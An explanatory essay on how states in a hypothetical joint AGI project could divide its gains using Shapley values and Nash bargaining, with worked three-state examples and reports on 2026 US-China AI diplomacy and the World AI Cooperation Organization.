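# Dividing the Gains of a Joint AGI Project: Shapley Shares and Nash Bargaining

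## What would the states be dividing, and what must they know to divide it?

In a joint AGI project, several states would together fund, supply and govern the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. No states have set one up. Some scholars want one because they fear an arms race between the United States and China. Any such project would need a rule for dividing what it earns.

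Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two well-known rules for dividing joint gains. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each state the average of what it adds to the group over every order in which the states could have joined. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, starts from what each state would have if talks failed and picks the division that maximizes the product of the states' gains over those amounts. Both rules need numbers, which are meaningless unless it is clear what the states are dividing.

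### The kinds of joint project

Proposals differ mostly in whom they admit and how much they centralise. The boldest politically is a merger of rivals. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose combining one of each country's best labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and putting both governments' AI investment behind the result. A club of allies would instead form around one leading state and exclude its rivals, at least at first. A looser arrangement would pool computers for researchers from many countries, much as states pool resources for particle physics at CERN. Clare, Manning and Dennis also make this comparison in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. The most centralised proposal is a worldwide monopoly, in which a single international body builds the most advanced AI and its members forbid everyone else to build it.

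### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are a long way from agreeing on how to divide the gains of a joint AGI project. In late September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel. China's Commerce Ministry counts a session during that month's trade talks as the first dialogue, according to Global Times'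 *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and both sides promised another exchange by the end of November.

The results in November were modest. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the Chinese side, Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI security risks. Neither account mentions a session of the new dialogue. The two leaders expect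 to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The other development is a treaty that representatives of 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the founding members, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, but does not name the United States. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports a November statement by China's Foreign Ministry that China has ratified the agreement and that the organisation has 38 founding members.

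None of the published accounts of these agreements sets out shares of the gains. The US-China texts deal with warnings and exchanges of views. The treaty's language comes closer, since the summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists "joint contribution and shared benefits" among the organisation's guiding ideas. But it doesn't include a formula for getting from a state's contribution to its benefit, which a division rule would provide.

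### What runs out and what can be copied

Some of what a joint project would produce is limited, so whatever one state receives leaves less for the others. This is true of revenue, computing time in data centres, and equity. Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments founded in 1964, for example, divided its ownership among its members.

A trained model, by contrast, is a set of computer files, and once it exists a second state can have a complete copy for almost nothing. Economists call such a good non-rivalrous, and Goldstein and Salib build their proposal on this property. If the leader shares its model, the laggard catches up at once, and nobody gains a decisive advantage from having the best AI.

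A division rule produces shares that add up to a fixed total. This is what makes revenue hard to divide, because more for one state means less for another. But three states can each have a full copy of a model, so the rule has nothing to split. They still have to decide whether to share copies, and they may disagree bitterly. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes how American companies keep most of their frontier models closed, with Anthropic and OpenAI both restricting access in China, while Chinese developers pursue wide adoption of open-source models. Percentage shares would not settle a dispute over who gets access.

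Clare and colleagues sort what states might share into development resources, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Proceeds are divisible, and access is mostly copyable. Some resources, such as datasets and descriptions of how to train a model, can also go to everyone, but a chip can serve only one user at a time. The World AI Cooperation Organization seems to lean towards sharing what can be copied. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists increasing access to AI technologies and services among the organization's objectives, and a body could do much of that without agreeing on shares.

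The distinction is less clear once someone wants to use the model. Running it takes inference compute, the computing power used to operate a finished model rather than train it. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country with 10,000 times less inference compute than its rival could run 10,000 times fewer copies, so equal access to the files would still leave it far behind. They conclude that the United States and China would have to split inference compute "roughly equally". Their argument seems right as an objection to very lopsided splits, but it doesn't show that the split must be equal. A 60-40 split would also avoid the disaster they describe, and they don't account for which country contributed more chips, researchers or money. The two countries would still need a division rule to choose among the splits that avoid that disaster.

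Compute is also what the two governments are furthest from sharing. Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. AsiaOne reports that days earlier the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

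A state with a military lead also loses something when it shares its model, even though sending the file is free, because part of the lead's value is that others lack it. Goldstein and Salib accept this in a way. They write that the only sacrifice peace on AI requires is "giving up a shot at ruling the world", and they think peace is worth it. A government that values that shot more highly will ask for compensation, which must come from things that can be divided.

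States could also divide votes in the project's governing body, though a larger share doesn't always give a state more power. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes one body in which the European Union holds 45% of the votes, against 10% for any other member. But many issues there require unanimity, and on those a member with 10% can block a decision as easily as the European Union can. So states would need to settle the voting rule before bargaining over vote shares.

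### Coalition values, surplus and side payments

Once the states know which gains are divisible, they have to estimate how much of those gains each possible group of states could produce. Game theory calls any such group a coalition, even if it has only one member. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is what its members could achieve without the other states. A state's solo value is its coalition value when it acts alone, which is what its own AGI effort is worth to it outside any agreement. The total gains are the value of the coalition that contains every state.

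The surplus is the part of the total that exists only because the states cooperate:

surplus = total gains − sum of what the states would have without agreement

If the surplus were zero, the states would have no reason for a joint project, at least none reflected in the numbers. Theorists usually make a stronger assumption, that two groups S and T with no member in common never lose by merging. In symbols, v(S and T together) ≥ v(S) + v(T). For AGI this is plausible but not guaranteed. A merged project could be slower than its parts if the members distrust each other enough to duplicate work or hold back their best people.

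A coalition's value also depends on what the states outside it do. One standard convention counts only what a coalition can guarantee itself, however the others behave. Goldstein and Salib argue that a state falling behind in the AGI race has a strong incentive to attack the leader before the lead becomes permanent. A leader that might face such an attack can guarantee itself much less than its program would be worth if no one attacked, so this convention would give it a low value. The example below uses a milder convention, which assumes that outsiders carry on with their own programs.

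In their simplest form, both rules also assume that the states can transfer gains to one another like money. Suppose a project's revenue arrives as 70 units in the leader's territory, 20 in the laggard's and 10 in the partner's, but the three have agreed on 50, 30 and 20. The leader then pays 10 units to each of the others. Game theorists call these transfers side payments. They rest on the assumption of transferable utility, which means that each unit the leader gives up is worth one unit to whoever receives it. This assumption allows a single number to represent a coalition's total gains, wherever they first arrive.

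Revenue comes fairly close to meeting that assumption. Other gains do so less well:

- Computing time could serve as a currency between allies, but US export controls currently stop most of the relevant transfers to China.
- Money may not buy what some states want from the project. Clare and colleagues note that sharing financial proceeds gives recipients the most flexibility, yet may do little for a state that wants to take part in developing AI itself.
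- Security is the hardest case. Goldstein and Salib argue that coming second could mean annihilation in a war, and it is difficult to name a payment that would make up for that.

Even cash may not transfer value one to one between rivals, because the leader may count the laggard's getting richer as a loss, separate from the money it pays. Assuming one-to-one transfer is therefore a simplification, and it is safer for a club of allies than for a project that includes both the United States and China.

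### Three states and seven numbers

An example with three states illustrates the definitions. The leader has the most advanced AI. The laggard has its own program, not far behind. The partner has no frontier program but has something the others need, such as cheap electricity, capital or chip-making equipment. The full project is worth 100 on an arbitrary scale. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them for real states.

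| Coalition | Value | Members' solo values added up | Extra from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Laggard alone | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Partner alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader and laggard | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Leader and partner | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Laggard and partner | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| All three | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The capability gap (how far the leader's AI is ahead of the laggard's) is narrow here, so the solo values of 30 and 20 are close. Any two of the states produce 20 more together than they would separately. The surplus of the full project is 100 − (30 + 20 + 0) = 50, so half of what the three could make depends on their reaching an agreement. The partner can produce nothing alone, but if it joins after the other two have teamed up, the value rises from 70 to 100.

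The Shapley value uses all seven figures in the table, while Nash bargaining uses only four: the total and each state's disagreement payoff, which is what that state gets if talks fail. The simplest choice, used in the example, is to set the disagreement payoffs equal to the solo values. This assumes that no two states would strike a deal after the three-way talks collapse, though they might well do so.

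As membership grows, the Shapley value soon requires far more estimates than Nash bargaining. For n states, the Shapley value needs 2ⁿ − 1 coalition values, and Nash bargaining needs n + 1 numbers. Ten states would need 1,023 estimates for the Shapley value and 11 for Nash bargaining. For 38 members, the number China's Foreign Ministry gives for its new organisation, the totals are about 275 billion and 39. No one would estimate billions of values one at a time, so a large project would have to treat similar members alike or use a formula.

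Nash bargaining needs fewer numbers but is still hard to apply, because governments have strong reasons to dispute them. According to ABC News, Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins". A government that believes this will put its solo value well above 30. If the leader persuades the other two that the right figure is 45, and the rest of the table stays the same, the surplus falls from 50 to 35.

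## How does the Shapley value turn contributions into shares?

The simplest way to reward states for their contributions is to give each one what the project would lose if it left. In the three-state example, the full project is worth 100. Without the leader, the laggard and the partner could produce 40, so the leader can claim 60. By the same reasoning, the laggard can claim 50 and the partner 30. These claims add up to 140, which is more than the 100 available.

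The overspending comes from double counting. If a gain needs two states, it disappears whichever of them leaves, so both claim all of it.

This problem gets worse the more the members depend on one another. *Links Are Not Enough* (Uchiyama, 2026) studies the trade agreements among 80 economies, which can contradict one another even when every pair has signed one. For example, three countries may all accept each other's product certificates while a firm still needs a different test at each border. Uchiyama measured how well three-party arrangements detect such contradictions, then calculated how far the measure would rise if all 80 economies added every arrangement open to them. The gain is 0.97. Without Ukraine the measure could not get above 0.071, so Ukraine's claim is about 0.90, more than nine-tenths of the total gain. Costa Rica's claim is nearly as large. The claims add up to 17.0,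 so no division can give every economy more than 5.7% of what it claims.

Part of this excess comes from the measure, which depends on the contradiction that the arrangements detect least well. One absent country can therefore reduce the measure almost to zero. An AGI project is probably less fragile, since the other members could often replace a missing state's money or electricity. It might be closer to the trade case if only one member could supply some essential chip-making equipment.

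Scaling the claims down proportionally until they fit the total would ignore what each state can do alone. The leader would get 60/140 of the total, or 42.9. If its solo program were worth 45 and nothing else changed, it would still get 42.9, so it would do better to leave.

### Averaging over the orders of joining

A different approach is to imagine the states joining the project one at a time and to pay each state what it adds when it joins. These payments always add up to the total, but a state's payment depends heavily on when it joins. Bax (2019), in *Computing a Data Dividend*, illustrates this problem with a jigsaw puzzle that is worth something only when complete. Whoever places the last piece collects the whole reward, so nobody wants to start and everybody hides a piece. In the three-state example, the leader adds 30 if it joins first and 60 if it joins last, so it too has a reason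 to wait.

Shapley's solution was to average over all the possible orders. Three states can join in six:

| Order of joining | Leader adds | Laggard adds | Partner adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, laggard, partner | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Leader, partner, laggard | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Laggard, leader, partner | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Laggard, partner, leader | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Partner, leader, laggard | 50 | 50 | 0 |
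| Partner, laggard, leader | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **46.7** | **36.7** | **16.7** |

Every row adds up to 100, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

The general formula groups together the orders that give the same marginal contribution. For state i in a project with n members, it is

φᵢ = sum, over every group S that includes i, of [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

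where s is the number of states in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The second bracket is what state i adds when it completes the group S. The first is the share of all orders in which this happens: the other s − 1 members of S can arrive in (s − 1)! orders before i, and the remaining n − s states can follow in (n − s)! orders. With three states, the weight is 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining each possible single state, and 1/3 for joining last. The leader's share is therefore 30/3 + 50/6 + 50/6 + 60/3 = 46.7.

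A large project could estimate Shapley shares from a sample of the coalition values instead of working out all of them. Uchiyama estimated shares for the 80 economies from 120 random orders of joining, with standard errors of one to two percentage points for the most important economies. The estimated shares are 9.2% for Ukraine, 6.8% for Costa Rica and zero for Germany. But even 120 orders can involve several thousand coalition values. Uchiyama could compute each one from treaty data, while governments planning an AGI project would have to argue about them.

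Another way to repair the original rule is to change the numbers it uses. *Potential, Value, and Consistency* (1989) proves that there is exactly one function, called the potential, for which the members' marginal contributions to it add up to what their group is worth. In the example, the potential of each state alone equals its solo value. The potential is 60 for the leader and laggard, 40 for the leader and partner, 30 for the laggard and partner, and 76.7 for all three. Each state can claim the amount by which the potential falls when that state is removed. The leader's claim is 76.7 − 30 = 46.7, the laggard's is 36.7 and the partner's is 16.7, the same as their Shapley shares.

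### Four conditions a treaty would have to accept

Averaging over orders can look arbitrary, since real states would join in one particular order. Shapley's defence in 1953 was to state some conditions, or axioms, that a division should meet, and to prove that only one rule meets them all. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives his original list, which has three axioms because the first does two jobs. Most later accounts separate these and list four:

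- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total. A treaty could not leave some of the gains unassigned. If the members wanted to help outsiders, they would have to set that money aside before applying the rule.
- Symmetry: two states that add the same amount to every group get the same share, whatever their population, history or military strength.
- Null player: a state that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
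- Additivity: if a project consists of two separate parts, dividing each part and adding up the shares gives the same result as dividing the whole. A treaty covering drug revenue and software revenue would pay each state the same whether the negotiators settled them together or apart.

The null-player condition would probably meet the most resistance in a project open to poor countries. A state with no chips, capital or researchers to offer would get nothing, even if AGI put many of its people out of work. Its negotiator could reasonably argue that contribution isn't the only ground for a share. Ordinary people may partly agree. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people dividing money for others chose splits between the Shapley value and an equal division.

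Large states are more likely to object to symmetry. A government that answers to a billion people may not accept the same share as a small neighbour that supplies the same number of chips.

Additivity is harder to assess because it sounds like bookkeeping. Negotiators routinely concede on one issue to gain on another, and additivity requires that such packages leave the final totals unchanged. A state that is good at assembling packages might object. But the case for the Shapley value doesn't depend on additivity. The requirement that a state's share depend only on its own marginal contributions can replace both additivity and the null-player axiom. Together with efficiency and symmetry, it leads to the same rule.

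*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman 1989) shows that the four conditions lead to the Shapley value even when they are applied only to the project itself, the smaller projects that groups of its members could run, and whatever results from adding and subtracting these. So a state that accepts all four conditions for this limited set, rather than for every conceivable project, has accepted the Shapley value for its own project. This assumes the states agree on who the players are and what each group is worth.

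### What a solo program earns

The Shapley value counts what a state could achieve alone as its contribution to an empty group. With n states, each comes first in 1/n of all orders, so its solo value enters its share with weight 1/n. In the example, the leader's solo value of 30 accounts for 10 of the 46.7 in its share.

This limits what a state can gain by exaggerating. If the leader claims a solo value of 45 instead of 30, its Shapley share rises by a third of the extra 15, from 46.7 to 51.7. The laggard and the partner lose 2.5 each, because they now seem to add less when they join the leader. In a ten-state project, the same exaggeration would raise the leader's share by only 1.5.

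A leader that really was stronger would usually do better than this. If its better program added 15 to every group that included it, the full project would be worth 115, and the leader would receive the whole increase. The leader's share therefore depends largely on whether the others believe its advantage would carry over into joint work. A leader arguing for Shapley shares would want to emphasise what its engineers could add to the project more than what they could do outside it.

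The rule also never pays a state less than its solo value as long as separate groups lose nothing by merging. Groups get a similar guarantee if each state adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller group within it. Game theorists call such a game convex, and Chessa and colleagues note that no group in a convex game could do better by leaving. The three-state example is convex. The leader and laggard, for instance, together get 83.3 but could make only 70 without the partner.

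### When bargaining leads to the same shares

The Shapley value can also predict the outcome of bargaining. Game theorists have designed bargaining procedures in which players who care only about their own payoffs receive their Shapley shares on average in equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. If talks over an AGI project worked like one of these procedures, the Shapley value would predict their average outcome.

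In *Bargaining Foundations of Shapley Value*, Gul (1989) modeled players who meet in random pairs. One player in each pair offers to buy the other's resources. If the other accepts, the seller leaves with the money and the buyer continues bargaining with the combined resources. This repeats until one player holds all the resources.

Suppose the leader and the partner meet first in the three-state example. After merging, they can make 50 without the laggard, who can make 20 alone. Bringing in the laggard adds 30 to the combined 70, and the two sides split this gain equally on average, so the merged pair can expect 65 and the laggard 35. Before the merger, the leader and the partner could expect 63.3 together, with 46.7 for the leader and 16.7 for the partner. Their deal gives them 1.7 more to share, and the laggard loses 1.7 by missing the first meeting. Each state is equally likely to miss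 the first meeting, so the average shares are 46.7 for the leader, 36.7 for the laggard and 16.7 for the partner.

Gul proved that payoffs in efficient equilibria approach the Shapley value as the time between meetings shrinks. Hart and Levy (1997) showed in *Efficiency Does Not Imply Immediate Agreement* that the proof wrongly assumes efficient players strike a deal at every meeting. In their counterexample, six players own raw material and two own factories. If the two factory owners meet first, efficiency requires them not to merge, because the owners of raw material will meet a factory owner sooner if there are still two. The result therefore needs the stronger assumption that every meeting ends in agreement.

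McQuillin and Sugden (2016), in *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*, repaired more of the theory by adding a deadline, so that every decision can be worked out backwards from the last round. As the number of rounds grows, every equilibrium approaches the Shapley value, provided no merger raises what an outsider can expect to receive. The three-state example meets this condition because whichever state is left out of the first deal loses 1.7.

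For AGI, a buy-out would require a government to sell its program to another state and withdraw from the talks, which is hard to imagine between the United States and China. Partnerships seem more realistic, but Gul's game no longer gives the Shapley value once players can form them.

Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and Value*, analysed a procedure that looks more like treaty talks. One state, picked at random, proposes a division to all the others, and everyone must accept. In the version that Chessa and colleagues describe, a proposer whose offer fails leaves with its solo value, and the rest continue without it. In equilibrium the others accept the first offer. The proposer keeps everything the project would lose without it, and the others get the Shapley shares of the smaller project they could run by themselves:

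| Who proposes | Leader gets | Laggard gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Laggard | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Partner | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 46.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 |

The Shapley value is only an average here, and the leader never actually gets 46.7. The proposer's advantage shrinks as a failed offer becomes less likely to force the proposer out. As that probability approaches zero, every proposal approaches the Shapley value.

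The procedure assumes that everyone knows every coalition's value, that payments transfer value one to one, and that adding a member never makes a group less valuable. It also assumes that the threat of exclusion is credible. If the other two rejected the leader's offer, they would be left with a project worth 40 while one worth 100 was still possible, so they would have a strong reason to invite the leader back. The prediction therefore seems unreliable for a state as hard to replace as the leader. The same procedure gives the Nash bargaining solution when only the full group gains by cooperating.

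Other bargaining procedures give different shares. Uchiyama also analysed talks in which a proposer needs only enough countries to reach a fixed target. As the countries become more patient, the ones the target can't be reached without split the entire gain equally, and the others get nothing. For one such target, ten of the 80 economies would each get a tenth. But averaged over a range of possible targets, the results come close to the Shapley value, with a correlation of 0.95 across the economies. The Shapley value may therefore predict shares better when states don't yet know how ambitious their project will be.

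### Giving states different weights

States that reject symmetry can use a weighted version of the Shapley value. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, point out that two players who add the same amount may differ in effort, bargaining ability or the number of people they represent. Each player therefore gets a weight, and when a gain needs several players, they share it in proportion to their weights. This is equivalent to averaging over orders in which heavier players tend to join later. In the three-state example, a state adds more by joining late, so extra weight raises its share.

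If the leader has a weight of 2 and the others 1 each, the shares become 51.7, 34.2 and 14.2. By coincidence, the shares would be the same if the leader instead exaggerated its solo value to 45. The axioms don't determine the weights, so the states would have to bargain over them too. Kalai and Samet suggest basing the weights on factors such as bargaining ability, patience or past experience.

Population is an obvious choice of weight, and Kalai and Samet identify special cases in which it is the right one. In one, a state contributes only if all of its people take part, and its weighted share then equals the sum of what its people would get as separate players. This case hardly fits an AI program, which a few thousand engineers can run without most of the country taking part. A populous state could still ask for a larger share on grounds of need or equality, but it would have to defend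 that claim separately from what it contributes.

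## How does Nash bargaining turn disagreement payoffs into shares?

In Nash bargaining, each state first receives its disagreement payoff, and the states then divide the surplus, which is 50 in the three-state example. The shares don't depend on what pairs of states could do together.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, studied two parties who could collaborate in more than one way, such as two trading nations, or an employer and a union. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that economists had long attributed the outcome of such talks to a vague "bargaining ability". Nash assumed instead that both parties are highly rational, bargain equally well and fully know each other's preferences. Governments negotiating over AGI would know much less about each other, since each would keep much of its program secret.

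### Nash's conditions

Nash measured each party's preferences in utility, a scale built from choices between gambles. If a government is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome and a coin toss between two others, the guaranteed outcome has a utility halfway between theirs. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

An agreement then has to meet four conditions:

- No other available agreement would be better for both parties.
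- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Changing the zero point or unit of one party's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- If the parties lose some options that they wouldn't have chosen anyway, they still make the same agreement. Theorists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Nash proved that only one rule meets them all. It picks the agreement that maximises

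(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is a party's utility from the agreement and d is its utility if talks fail. With more states, the product has one factor for each.

The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product and chooses the units so that each party gains exactly 1 from it. No other available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the first one would have a product above 1. If the parties could choose from a larger, symmetrical set of agreements whose gains add up to at most 2, they would have to gain equally and waste nothing, so they would choose 1 each. The real set lacks only options that they would have passed over, so they make the same choice there.

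### Dividing money

The rule becomes much simpler when gains transfer one to one, like money. Suppose two states gain a and b over their disagreement payoffs. Giving each of them the average instead leaves the sum unchanged and raises the product by ((a − b)/2)². The product is therefore largest when all the gains are equal, and for n states

share = disagreement payoff + surplus / n

| State | Disagreement payoff | Part of the surplus | Share |
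|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 30 | 16.7 | 46.7 |
| Laggard | 20 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Partner | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The product of the gains here is about 4,630. A division of 50, 30 and 20 would give gains of 20, 10 and 20, with a product of 4,000. The shares in the table match the Shapley shares because of this example's coalition values, and the two can differ in other cases.

The economist Rasmusen's intuition for the equal split is that whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough.

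A state can gain more by exaggerating its solo value under Nash bargaining than under the Shapley value. If the leader claims 45 instead of 30, its share rises by 10, to 56.7, under Nash bargaining, but by only 5 under the Shapley value. With ten states, the increases would be 13.5 and 1.5.

Money also affects how much there is to divide. In an example of Nash's, Bill and Jack can only barter. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, but Bill has no way to compensate Jack at a smaller loss to himself. If those values were sums of money and Bill could pay cash, he would keep the ball. The best trade would then create 18 instead of 17, and each would gain 9. Rival states that couldn't compensate each other with cash or computing time might have to hand over things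 they value more than the recipient does.

### Attitudes to risk

States may not value money in proportion to its amount. Suppose two states are dividing 100 and would have nothing without a deal. One values money linearly, while the other values it by its square root, so 100 has a utility of 10 and 25 has a utility of 5. The second state would accept a certain 25 in place of an even chance of 100, which makes it risk-averse. Nash bargaining gives it a third of the money:

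| Linear state gets | Square-root state gets | Product of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 × 7.07 = 354 |
| 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 × 5.77 = 385 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 × 4.47 = 358 |

A 1930 argument by Frederik Zeuthen helps explain why the more cautious state gets a smaller share. Suppose the linear state demands 66.7 and the square-root state holds out for 50. The linear state would accept up to a 25% risk that talks collapse rather than settle for an equal split. The square-root state would accept a risk of only up to 18% rather than settle for 33.3, so it concedes first. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that Zeuthen's reasoning leads to the Nash solution.

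In AGI talks, the cautious party would probably be a state whose economy depended heavily on getting a deal. It would do well to hide this. Caution reduces a party's share when the parties are dividing something certain, but the proceeds of an AGI project would be uncertain. In that case, caution can sometimes help a state, because the others have to compensate it for taking the risk.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky alternative

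Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition critics have most often wanted to replace. Suppose two states that would each get nothing without a deal are dividing 100, and export controls prevent the laggard from receiving more than 50. Nash bargaining still gives each state 50, because the controls rule out only divisions that the states wouldn't have chosen. The leader could object that it might have received up to 100, and the laggard only up to 50.

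*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed a rule that takes this into account. Each party's gain is proportional to the most it could have gained, so the leader gets 66.7 and the laggard 33.3. The risk-averse state in the earlier example gets 38.2, slightly more than under Nash bargaining. When money is freely transferable and nothing caps anyone's share, the most each state could gain is the whole surplus, and the two rules give the same division.

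### Bargaining weights

Nash's assumption of equal bargaining skill can be relaxed by raising each state's gain to a power, its bargaining weight, before multiplying the gains together. When the states can pay each other in money, they then divide the surplus in proportion to their weights. If the leader has a weight of 2 and the others 1 each, the leader takes half of the surplus of 50, and the shares become 55, 32.5 and 12.5.

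One defensible way to set the weights is by each party's patience. In a standard model, two parties take turns making offers until one accepts, and both lose by waiting. When the time between offers is very short, each party's weight is inversely proportional to the rate at which it discounts the future. A government that discounts by 5% a year would therefore get two-thirds of the surplus against one that discounts by 10%. It isn't obvious which side would be more patient in AGI talks. The leader might be willing to wait if its advantage was growing, as might a laggard that expected to catch up.

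Without some such source, the weights don't explain the shares, because they can be chosen to produce any division of the total that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. Each state's weight only has to equal its fraction of the surplus in that division. For shares of 50, 30 and 20, the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. For shares of 80, 20 and 0, they are 1, 0 and 0, so a negotiator could call a division a Nash bargain even if it gave one state the whole surplus. A treaty that used weights would need to base them on something measurable and fix them before anyone worked out the shares.

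### What counts as talks failing?

So far, the disagreement payoff has been the same as the solo value. This is an assumption, and it can greatly increase the leader's share. Suppose a leader with a solo value of 60 and a laggard with a solo value of 0 bargain over total gains of 100. The usual formula splits the surplus of 40 equally, so the leader gets 80 and the laggard gets 20.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models bargaining as alternating offers and considers two reasons to settle: impatience, and the risk that negotiations break down. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, but the correct disagreement point depends on which pressure is leading the parties to agree.

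If the leader's solo program keeps producing value while talks continue, its solo value belongs in the disagreement point. The two states then lose only the surplus by delaying, and they split that surplus equally, which gives an 80/20 division. Similarly, the disagreement point in a strike is the income that the workers and the firm have during the strike.

The result is different if the leader gets nothing from its program until it leaves the talks permanently. Neither side then gets anything while they bargain, so equally patient states would split the 100 evenly if neither could leave. Since the leader can get 60 by leaving, the laggard has to offer 60. It has no reason to offer more, so the split is 60/40.

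An exit has no effect if it is worth less than the party's share of the bargain. If the leader's solo value were 40, the usual formula would give the leader 70. Treated as an exit, the same 40 would leave the split at 50/50, because the laggard could ignore a threat to give up 50 for 40. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton found in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) that this prediction did better than the usual formula in the laboratory.

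Talks can also break down without anyone choosing to end them, for instance when a government falls. Osborne (2018) works through this case in *ECO2030*, a set of graduate lecture slides. If each refusal carries a 10% risk of breakdown, after which the states go solo, the leader gets 81.1 when it makes the first offer and 78.9 when the laggard does. As the risk approaches zero, both figures approach 80. The solo value affects the split here even though the leader never chooses to leave, because any refusal might leave it with that value.

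When the parties are also impatient, a breakdown payoff counts for less. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give a formula that multiplies it by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur and ρ is the discount rate. With a breakdown rate of 10% a year and a discount rate of 5% for both states, the leader's 60 counts as 40:

| How the leader's solo value of 60 enters the talks | Leader | Laggard |
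|---|---|---|
| The leader earns it while talks continue | 80 | 20 |
| An outside event may end the talks, and waiting costs nothing | 80 | 20 |
| An outside event may end the talks, and both sides are impatient | 70 | 30 |
| The leader can collect it only by walking out | 60 | 40 |

A real leader would presumably keep its program running during talks, which favours 80/20, unless the states had agreed beforehand to freeze their solo programs. Under a freeze, a state could go solo only by leaving the talks, and the leader could lose up to 20. The laggard therefore has a reason unrelated to safety to ask for a freeze, and the leader has a reason to refuse.

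The 60/40 result also depends on the assumption that a state can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to improve its terms. If the leader can leave as soon as the laggard refuses the leader's offer, the model has several equilibria, and in some of them the laggard believes that offer is final. A leader that could bind itself to a final demand would be in an even stronger position. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that negotiators can often do this, because the other side can dismiss a final demand as bluster unless the party making it would be better off carrying out its threat.

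Osborne notes that when three or more parties take turns making offers and all must agree, any division can be an equilibrium. Getting a single prediction requires assuming that each party keeps making the same offer. The predicted division is then close to an equal split if the parties are patient.

Smaller groups can also threaten to leave. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) extends Nash's conditions to cover these threats. In its solution, what a group could achieve alone only sets a minimum for its members' shares and is not subtracted before the surplus is divided. A single state's solo value is subtracted if the state has it before any group forms, but only sets a minimum if the state would get it by going off alone.

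The choice makes a large difference in the three-state example. If solo programs yield nothing during talks, all three disagreement payoffs are 0, and an equal split gives each state 33.3. No state would leave alone, because 33.3 is more than any state's solo value. But the leader and the laggard would together get 66.7, and they could make 70 without the partner. Raising their combined share to 70 gives 35 to the leader, 35 to the laggard and 30 to the partner. Compared with the usual formula, the leader loses 11.7 and the partner gains 13.3, even though every coalition value is unchanged.

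### Choosing threats

In all these versions, the disagreement payoffs are fixed before the talks begin. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) let the parties choose them. Each party first commits to a threat, an action it will take if there is no deal. Then both state their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both carry out their threats.

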